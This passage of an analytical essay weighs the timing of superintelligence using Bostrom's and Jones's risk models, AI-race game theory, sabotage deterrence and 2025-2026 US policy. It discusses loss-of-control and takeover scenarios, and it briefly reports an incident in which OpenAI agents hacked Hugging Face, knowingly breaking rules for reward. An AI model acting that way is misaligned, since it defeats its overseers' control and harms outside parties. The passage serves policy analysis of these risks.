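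Discounting, which means giving less weight to later benefits, also lowers the acceptable risk. At 3% a year, the 40 remaining years in Bostrom's model are worth about 18 years and the 1,400 years are worth about 33, so the acceptable risk drops from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the acceptable risk would rise to about 72%. Economists often discount in this way. Many philosophers object to caring less about someone's life merely because it comes later, but a government that discounts the benefits of its railways would need a reason to treat this project differently.

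Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances, and asks how long to wait. The table gives some of the results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Best wait with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | a tenth | none | none |
| 20% | a tenth | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 20% | half | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
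| 50% | a hundredth | none | 29 years |
| 50% | a tenth | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | a tenth | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

The longest worthwhile delays come when safety research advances at a moderate pace, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Most worthwhile delays are shorter than ten years unless the initial risk is very high.

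These waits are probably too short, because Bostrom's model has 2.5% of people dying each year, more than three times the real rate. He chose that figure because it gives an average of 40 more years of life, but a constant rate puts many of the deaths too early. In the model, 22% of people die within ten years, compared with about 7% at the present rate, so it overstates what people would lose by waiting.

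The best wait depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Suppose the risk of failure is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting the first year lowers the risk by 2 points. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die each year. Multiplying that by the chance of success, about 80%, gives a loss of 2 points. The gain and loss are nearly equal, so the best wait is only eight months. If 0.75% of people die each year, the loss is 0.6 points, and waiting remains worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 6%, which takes about eleven years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be many times eight months.

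Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to go much faster once researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until AGI exists. Research then cuts it at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before slowing further. Under this model, if the government could choose, its best option would be to skip the five years entirely and then pause for 1.3 years.

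By these figures, the risk at launch would be about 10%, roughly what it would have been without the hurry. If the government hurried and then failed to pause, the risk would be 20%. The advice is therefore good only for someone who can pause. Bostrom says that the leading developers are at most a few months ahead of each other, so a 16-month pause would use up any lead and could continue only if rivals also slowed down. The burst of safety progress is also an assumption. Researchers would probably learn a lot from the real system, but nobody knows whether four months would be enough.

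He also warns that a badly run pause could do harm. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI made a dangerous jump when it ended. A temporary ban might also quietly become permanent.

Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader on LessWrong expected people to quote the paper in favour of speed and forget its qualifications. Bostrom does say that no particular policy follows from his models, and that choosing the best date would require weighing things he left out, including future generations. Anyone who accepts his 2003 argument would give future generations more weight than everything in the table.

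### How much risk wealth is worth

Bostrom's models are mainly about longer lives. Charles Jones, the economist who studied "weak links", asks how much risk people should accept for the sake of faster growth. In his simplest model, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and adds a small yearly risk of extinction. People should keep using it as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < growth rate

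The value of a year of life is what people would pay for it, divided by what they consume in a year. Americans now value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six. Multiplying that ratio by a yearly risk of 1% gives 6%, which is below the 10% threshold, so they should use the AI. The ratio rises as they get richer, because they have more to lose, and they should stop when it reaches ten.

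How soon that happens depends on γ, which also affected interest rates in the debt calculation. Here it measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing cannot rise above a certain level, however wealthy the person becomes.

If γ, which measures risk aversion, is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. Both results assume a 1% risk of extinction each year. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, whatever the value of γ. A year of life is assumed to be worth six times a year's consumption, so the expected yearly loss would be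 12% of consumption, which is more than the 10% gained from growth.

Jones's second model, like Bostrom's, has a single risk at the moment people adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. "Singularity" here means that consumption immediately becomes infinite, and "longer lives" means that AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200.

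| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies barely more risk than 10% growth does, because people's well-being is already near its upper limit and more wealth adds little. Longer lives justify far more risk, since they are the same kind of good that extinction takes away. Jones finds the results for γ near 1 unappealing and says that much of economics assumes a higher value. If he is right, a finance minister who wants the Singularity for its growth should accept only a small risk of extinction, and the case for a large risk depends almost entirely on medical advances that lengthen lives.

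In Jones's model with γ at 2, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk for a Singularity without longer lives from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the Singularity also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because everyone born later would live longer too. Concern for the future made people extremely cautious in *Astronomical Waste* because they could wait and still reach the stars, whereas Jones's government must take the gamble or give up the technology for ever. Jones acknowledges that waiting until the risk stops falling may be best.

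A government can also pay to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which American officials commonly value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the cases he considers, the country should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on safety, even if it cares only about people now alive. His central estimate is 15.8% of GDP, which assumes that half of the risk cannot be removed and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Both assumptions are guesses, and if safety spending achieves very little, the best amount can be zero. Still, the result gives premise 3 a use that does not depend on speed, because a state could improve the Singularity without bringing it forward.

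### Odds that nobody knows

Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% in his first model "completely made up". With γ at 1, people should use AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and not at all if it is 2%. Surveys do not resolve the uncertainty. When researchers asked more than 2,500 AI specialists about existential risk from AI, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In Jones's table, the cutoff risk for 10% growth with γ at 2 is 4.9%, so a government that relied on the 5% answer would reject AI by a margin of 0.1 percentage points.

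Even if a government knew that the risk of extinction was exactly 10%, it could not decide whether to wait without knowing how much another year would lower that risk, which is even harder to estimate. Safety researchers can show that a technique makes today's models behave better, but nobody can yet convert such a result into percentage points of extinction risk.

Bostrom proposes using test results to decide when to launch. In one version of his model, the government does not know the risk and treats seven values between 1% and 99% as equally likely. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years because systems that keep passing can launch early. Testing helps only if the government acts on the results, so a government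 that had publicly promised the Singularity by a certain date would lose much of the benefit.

### Consent

A government that chose the Singularity would be choosing for everyone, unlike a heart patient who chooses surgery for herself. If the country had 4% of the world's people, 96% of those it endangered would be foreigners, who have no vote in the matter.

The best launch date would also differ from person to person. Bostrom thinks that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst-off would therefore move faster. Jones expects a similar split by income, because extra consumption is worth more to the poor. These are judgements about people's interests, and their choices may differ. Bostrom mentions that an old person might want to wait for the sake of a grandchild.

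The people who control the launch of AGI may have interests of their own. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher one. He inferred that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, presumably because such people would launch a safer system sooner.

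Delay also harms people without their consent, since nobody asks the 62 million people who die each year whether they would accept the risk of moving faster. This is a serious argument, though most legal systems treat exposing people to a new danger more severely than failing to rescue them from an old one. Jones adds that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, while many people feel that extinction is worse. If they are right, the risks his table lists as acceptable are too high.

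### What narrower AI could save

Deaths count against delay only if nothing short of the Singularity would have prevented them. If narrower AI, such as a system that designs drugs but cannot do other work, halved the death rate, it would save 31 million people a year. Delay would then account for half as many deaths, and the break-even would drop from about 0.75 points to less than 0.4.

Bostrom accepts this and gives a more extreme example. If people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, without AGI, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with about the same risk of dying first as they now face in less than ten. He also assumes, in the scenario where AGI is five years away, that the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI exists but before anyone deploys it. If the initial risk from AGI is 80%, the best pause then grows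 from 2.2 years to 7.4, or to 22 if he also halves the discount rate to 1.5%. If the initial risk is 20%, the pause grows only from nine months to 1.3 years.

He doubts that medicine will improve this much before AGI, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. The same trials would delay a superintelligence's cures, unless it could predict a drug's effects well enough for regulators to skip some of the testing. A government that wanted to save lives could therefore start by paying for faster trials and medical AI. This selective support for medicine would save lives even if the Singularity never came.

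## The argument that a rival country will get there first

A government can weigh delay against risk, as Bostrom and Jones do, only if it controls when superintelligence is launched. If a rival is close behind, waiting may let the rival launch first. Some people who are in no hurry for superintelligence, and some who dread it, therefore want their own country to build it quickly. Their argument has four steps.

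1. The first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage over all the others.
2. A rival country is trying to build it.
3. If one country holds back, the rival will carry on.
4. So the country should get there first.

Someone can accept this argument without thinking that the Singularity would be good. They only have to think that a rival's Singularity would be worse than their own country's, which is a much weaker claim than premise 2. A government that hurried for this reason alone would be relieved to learn that nobody could build superintelligence. The argument also makes national leadership the goal, which conflicts with the Globalism of the early Singularitarians.

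### Who makes the argument

The best-known demand comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its annual report of November 2024 made 32 recommendations, according to the news site MeriTalk, and the top one was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission expected AGI to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", so it probably meant something close to superintelligence. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission as calling the United States and China "neck and neck" on important new technologies in general, which doesn't show that they are level on AGI. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate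 AI companies much.

*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, calls for several Manhattan Projects. The think tank reasons that AGI depends less purely on hardware than the space race did, so the government can run parallel "moonshots" and improve the odds that one succeeds. Under its plan, a general would run a large computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area. A national infrastructure bank would lend money to private builders, and the National Security Council would prepare ways to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries had turned against the United States.

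The Project promises American dominance "for the next century", but the memo describes the programmes as affordable and names nothing that the government should give up for them. A guiding goal would require such sacrifices, so the memo proposes a very large programme rather than a guiding goal.

Sexton reaches step 3 more quickly. He argues that if American companies stopped developing AI, companies in China and elsewhere would gladly fill the gap, and the future of AI might come under authoritarian control. He would rather lawmakers work with the companies that already lead than start a Manhattan Project. He compares the United States continuing development with it stopping alone, but leaves out the case in which both countries hold back, which is what most of the dispute is about.

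### Two payoff tables

Suppose a country and its rival each choose whether to hold back or race. In the table, the first number in each cell is what the country gets and the second is what its rival gets. Higher numbers are better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Country races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the rival can reason the same way, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post, finds the same structure in the popular argument that if "we" don't build AGI, "they" will.

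Racing alone is worth 4 only if the winner keeps control of what it has built. If a superintelligence might escape control and harm the winner too, racing alone is worth less, say 2.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Country races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the country should hold back if its rival does, though it should still race if its rival races. A race remains possible, but neither side has a reason to start one while it trusts the other to hold back. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above one half.

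The second table is a little unrealistic, because a runaway system would also harm the country that held back. A more realistic version starts from the first table and subtracts the same 2 points from every outcome in which either country races. The country still needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. If the expected harm is 4 points, 25% confidence is enough. If it is less than 1 point, the country should race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

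Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, give a more general version. A country should race against a rival that holds back if

increase in its chance of being first × (value of being first − value of being second) > expected shared harm

Suppose racing raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, and being first is worth 10 points more than being second. Racing then gains the country 3 points, so restraint is stable if the expected harm from racing is above 3 points. If racing raised the chance only to 60%, a harm above 1 point would be enough. So people who agree about the danger can still disagree about racing, because they disagree about how big the prize is or how much speed improves the odds of winning it.

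The RAND model assumes that both governments make the same estimate of the risks. In practice they may not, and one government that thinks the risk is small is enough to start a race. If American officials believed the first table and Chinese officials believed the second, the Americans would race whatever China did, and the Chinese would race in response.

### What winning would be worth

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) addresses the number for racing alone. It assumes, without arguing for it, that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, and concludes that anyone who believes this (step 1) should expect a race to go very badly.

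A decisive advantage would have to come suddenly and defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If it came slowly, other countries would keep up, or would see it coming and interfere. If the United States were on course for such an advantage, China would expect to lose its means of defending itself and might attack American data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. The United States could hardly hide a project of this size. Good security would stop Chinese spies from stealing the research and shrinking the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack. China might wait if it thought it could win the race itself, but in a race that close neither country would have time to spare for safety.

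Step 1 also makes losing control of the system more dangerous, since a system that can overwhelm any army can overwhelm its owner's army. The sudden leap that makes the advantage decisive gives researchers very little time to adapt their safety methods. Even if the system stays under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. That would make a coup much easier, so the United States could lose its own democracy even after winning a race meant to protect democracy.

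Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with a payoff table in which mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, both racing 1 and holding back alone 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which doesn't fit the game they describe.) With those numbers, a country should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will. This threshold depends heavily on the 10, which is an assumption.

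Another of their examples shows how a government could accept the danger and still race. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as a loss of control, they will build their own. They would change their minds if better information lowered their estimate of the chance that China will build one to below 10%.

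The trap applies only to people who hold the strong form of step 1. The Special Competitive Studies Project compares AGI with electrification, which spread through many countries without letting the first one dictate to the rest. Sexton thinks, based on the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, that an intelligence explosion might come with rapid worldwide proliferation. If either is right, a race is less likely to cause a war, but coming second also does a country much less harm, so the case for hurrying is weaker.

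War may also be less likely than the model implies. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, at least until one side's systems are visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A government that announced the Singularity as its national goal would make rivals more likely to take superintelligence seriously, which would raise the risk of an attack.

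In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. On that assumption, even a country certain to win would be better off gaining nothing than racing if losing control were more than 5.7 times as bad as a safe win would be good. People who expect a loss of control to mean extinction, rather than an expensive accident, will think it easily passes that threshold.

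Roussel and colleagues' model also covers cases where one country is ahead. The two countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. When one has a clear lead, it may prefer to pause while the other keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues concede that there is currently only limited room for a moratorium.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a different case for speed in 2024, arguing that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. That would be a good use of a lead, but racing doesn't necessarily produce one. In the RAND model, if both countries speed up, each still has a 50% chance of being first, and both face the extra danger. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on an American government that cares about safety and a Chinese government that either accepts American terms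 or loses a confrontation whose harm is bearable.

### Whether anyone could check

Suppose both countries agree to hold back, and each starts racing only if it catches the other cheating. Suppose also that it catches the cheating early enough for both to end up with 1 point. In the first table, a country that cheats then gets 4 points if it isn't caught and 1 if it is. Keeping the agreement earns 3 points, so cheating is worth less on average if inspectors catch more than a third of cheats. Verification can therefore make restraint stable even in the prisoner's dilemma. In the second table, inspectors who caught half of all cheats would reduce the trust each side needs from 50% to 25%.

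Katzke and Futerman think such inspection is feasible. Satellites can detect the enormous data centres involved, and governments could add outside auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring features in the chips. Arms control often fails because inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. Katzke and Futerman expect this balance to be easier to strike for a superintelligence project than for most weapons, since a country could keep the project separate from its army's computers.

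Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) disagree in *Superintelligence Strategy*, saying that the means of verification don't exist, so each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on with its own. A satellite can find a large data centre but can't show whether the chips inside are training a more powerful model or answering customers' questions. An inspector who could tell would probably learn a good deal about the company's technology. Katzke and Futerman accept that inspection would also get harder if developers could spread training over many sites or came to need far less computing power, which is also a problem for MIRI's proposed halt.

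Waiting may not make agreement easier. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. If careful development brings higher returns than racing until AGI arrives, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems far off, because a country that cheats has more years of those returns to lose. But *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents another RAND model, in which risks that build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation. Governments may therefore have to choose between seeking agreement early, when cheating is least tempting, and waiting until they are most alarmed about the risks.

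### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for AI. They argue that satellites would detect the site, that many of its best researchers would be Chinese nationals, and that China would respond if the United States tried to gain a monopoly. They also doubt that a voluntary halt would last, because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking.

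"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that countries deter one another by threatening sabotage. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that saw a rival bidding for dominance could use spies to find the project and insiders to corrupt its training data. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Building data centres underground would be a poor defence, because it could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars.

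In the first table, sabotage has about the same effect as inspection. Suppose a country that races alone gets 1 point when sabotage stops it. If sabotage would succeed more than a third of the time, racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. Neither country needs to trust the other or sign anything. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the superpowers are already in this position, but want governments to make it safer by agreeing on clear steps of escalation and keeping data centres away from cities.

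Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence promising but see several ways for it to fail. Sabotage could escalate into war. It would probably slow AI progress without stopping it for good. And if companies learned to protect their systems from hackers, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would make any crisis far more dangerous. Nor can a government count AI capabilities as it counts bombers, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. (Dung is also an author of the papers by Rendall and Roussel and their colleagues, so their agreement on the dangers of racing counts for less than three separate opinions would.)

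Hendrycks and colleagues still want the United States to compete with China by making its own advanced chips and using AI in its economy and armed forces. They object to a sprint for superintelligence, partly because they expect frightened officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. They would prefer a limit near the three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, when scientists feared the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton's limit is thousands of times stricter than the lowest acceptable risk in Jones's table.

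### Whether China is racing

If the first table is right, the United States should race whatever China does, so China's intentions hardly matter. In the second table, China's intentions determine whether the United States should race.

The Special Competitive Studies Project names the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence as national programmes that openly aim at AGI. It also cites Xi Jinping's statements that China must lead the world in AI by 2030, and notes that China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank whose objection Roussel and colleagues discuss, points to Alibaba's chief executive, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

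This is good evidence that some Chinese researchers want AGI and that a large Chinese company wants superintelligence, but weak evidence that the Chinese state has put either goal ahead of its other aims. A country could lead the world in AI by using it in more factories and hospitals than any other country. Two institutes are far smaller than the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of American GDP by Hendrycks and colleagues' figures. The Special Competitive Studies Project itself reports that private investment in AI in 2023 was almost nine times as large in the United States as in China.

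Rendall and colleagues don't think China is clearly racing to reach superintelligence first. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that accompanied the nuclear arms race, and they find little evidence of such a race in China's public statements or behaviour. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if the government sees them as a national asset. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

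Most of this evidence is second-hand, and a government would not discuss a secret programme in public. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. It seems likely that China wants very good AI and has not yet decided whether it wants superintelligence before everyone else.

American policy could affect that decision. In the second table, the Chinese government should hold back if it is 60% confident that the United States will do the same. If the Commission's recommendation or a president's speech lowers that confidence to 40%, the Chinese government should race, even though its goals have not changed. Americans who had warned that China would race would then appear to have been right.

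### The argument over pace in 2026

In September 2026 President Trump played down calls to slow AI development. He declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States led China and would stay ahead. A month earlier Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Other industry leaders had moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman quote him as an advocate of the decisive advantage. In September 2026 he published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

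People who want a slower pace have more evidence than they had in 2024. Rendall and colleagues point to an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a sign that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward. The hack falls far short of defeating an army, but it is a reason to lower the estimated chance that racing alone would go well. Many voters seem to have lowered their estimates. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They argue that a moratorium becomes more likely as people take the danger more seriously. But the estimates of the people in charge matter most, and Trump doesn't appear to have changed his.

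Trump's government has not consistently acted as if it were in a decisive race. It has loosened export controls several times, and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed step 1 would be unlikely to let its rival buy the chips it needs. Trump's claim that America is ahead also weakens his case against slowing down, since a country that is ahead has more room to slow down for safety than one that is behind.

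*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and learn to counter the new military abilities that AI might give its adversaries. This policy requires neither winning the race nor slowing it. If it worked, holding back while a rival raced would be less dangerous. In the second table, holding back alone is worth 0, and raising that value above 1 would make restraint the better choice whatever China did.

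## How far governments have adopted the goal

A government may build data centres to race a rival or to reach the Singularity, so its official documents are better evidence of its goal. The questions to ask of each document are whether it names the Singularity, AGI or superintelligence as something the government wants to bring about, whether it supplies money or legal powers, and whether it gives officials a way to measure progress. A further question is whether the aim prevails when it conflicts with the government's other aims, as a guiding goal must.

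In 2026 President Trump made "Super Intelligence" an official term in the United States, and it now appears in the names of a safety accord, a testing centre and two task forces. But the official definition covers ordinary AI, and the programme closest to what Singularitarians wanted began before he adopted the term.

### NASA and Singularity University

The word "Singularity" had a small official role much earlier. Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped found, opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, with NASA's support. It aimed to prepare future leaders for accelerating change.

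That is closer to a contingency plan than a goal. NASA did not start ranking its missions by how much each would speed up the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

### Dominance in AI

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, President Trump issued an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order gives three reasons for seeking dominance: national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing (Federal Register, 2025).

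Trump values dominance as a means, but it could still be a guiding goal, since most Singularitarians also want the Singularity for what it would bring. However, dominance, like leadership, is measured against other countries, and the policy does not call for AI of any particular ability. The policy also does not rank flourishing, competitiveness and security for cases where they conflict.

The order gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan, which he released in July 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the plan called for officials to examine and remove "onerous regulations" that hinder American leadership in AI. Removing rules can speed up whatever companies already want to build, whether or not that is superintelligence. In December Trump repeated the aim in another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register,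 2025), writing that leadership in AI would promote security and "dominance across many domains".

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, comes closer to settling a conflict between speed and safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order requires agencies to protect federal systems against attacks that use AI and to work with companies on security. But Trump ruled out making developers obtain a licence before they release a new model, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A licensing system would let officials block models they thought dangerous, but it would also slow the release of safe ones, and Trump decided that speed mattered more.

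A government devoted to the Singularity might make the same choice, although one that took Good's proviso about control seriously might well want licences. The choice settles only a dispute between innovation and one kind of regulation. It doesn't give AI priority over pensions, schools or the armed forces in the budget.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as a national effort to use AI to transform scientific research and speed up discovery. The Secretary of Energy must combine the national laboratories, their supercomputers and their scientific data into one system, which will include a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform". In a closed loop, an AI picks an experiment, laboratory equipment carries it out, and the AI uses the result to pick the next one.

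Of these programmes, this one most resembles the loop that economists study, in which machines do research and better technology pays for more machines. It also addresses a bottleneck that better software alone cannot remove, because automated equipment can run experiments overnight, although the chemical reactions themselves would be no faster. If researchers used the platform to design better computer chips, the government would be contributing to what Forethought calls an AI-technology explosion, whether or not it intended to.

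Officials describe other aims for the Genesis Mission than the Singularity. Its discoveries should address "pressing national challenges", according to the order as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the text of the order in the Federal Register, opens by placing America in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI. Better batteries or reactor materials would count as a success even if no machine ever became cleverer than its users. The obvious measure of progress is the speed of discovery. This is hard to measure because one discovery can matter more than a thousand others, and it would not show how far off superintelligence is.

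Trump could order the Energy Department to reorganise its laboratories and computers, but only Congress could appropriate more money for it. The same limit applies to every executive order described here. A president can redirect an agency's existing resources and request more, but reorganising public finances around the Singularity would require Congress to agree, probably every year.

### A new name for AI

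On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times printed the text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. They do not have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

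For now, "Super Intelligence" in Trump's order means the same thing as "AI", and the order takes its definition from an existing statute. Mondaq's legal analysis, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, summarises that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. Satellite navigation systems and bank programs for scoring loan applications would seem to qualify. Because the United States has had technology that meets this definition for decades, the order cannot make superintelligence a target.

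The definition may change. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the abilities described in the order's opening section. If Congress limited the term to systems that outperform people at nearly all cognitive work, the legal meaning would match the technical one. But the opening section describes systems that "amplify human ingenuity" and help people do things in science and medicine that they could not do before. A very good tool can do that without being more intelligent than its user. Lawmakers could use even the strictest definition in a law to promote superintelligence or to ban it.

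*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes Trump's campaign as an attempt to rebrand AI as "superintelligence", an existing term of art. According to Hindustan Times, the purpose was to improve AI's public image when many Americans blamed it for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI, and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. A government would need to win these people over whether its guiding goal was superintelligence or it wanted data centres for ordinary commercial reasons, so the rebranding is equally consistent with both.

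Trump has kept pressing the term. In October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" On 28 November he wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, would soon make the term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'*. If the Commission adopted such a rule, the term would have legal force outside the government for the first time, and companies would have to change what they call their products, though not the products themselves.

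### The White House Accord

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out what the companies promised:

1. Internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
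2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the process and receives the reports.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, or the heads of AMD and Palantir. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

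Despite its name, the Accord contains no commitment to create superintelligence. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, its stated purpose is to give companies, customers and the public more confidence that advanced AI operates safely. An audit of a company's safeguards would not show how close the company was to superintelligence.

The Accord could still support the second half of premise 3, that state action can improve the Singularity. But the companies bear the cost of the controls, while the government gives up nothing it would otherwise have done. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The instruction to press ahead came more from Trump's politics than from the Accord's text, which lists only safeguards.

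### The Super Intelligence Force

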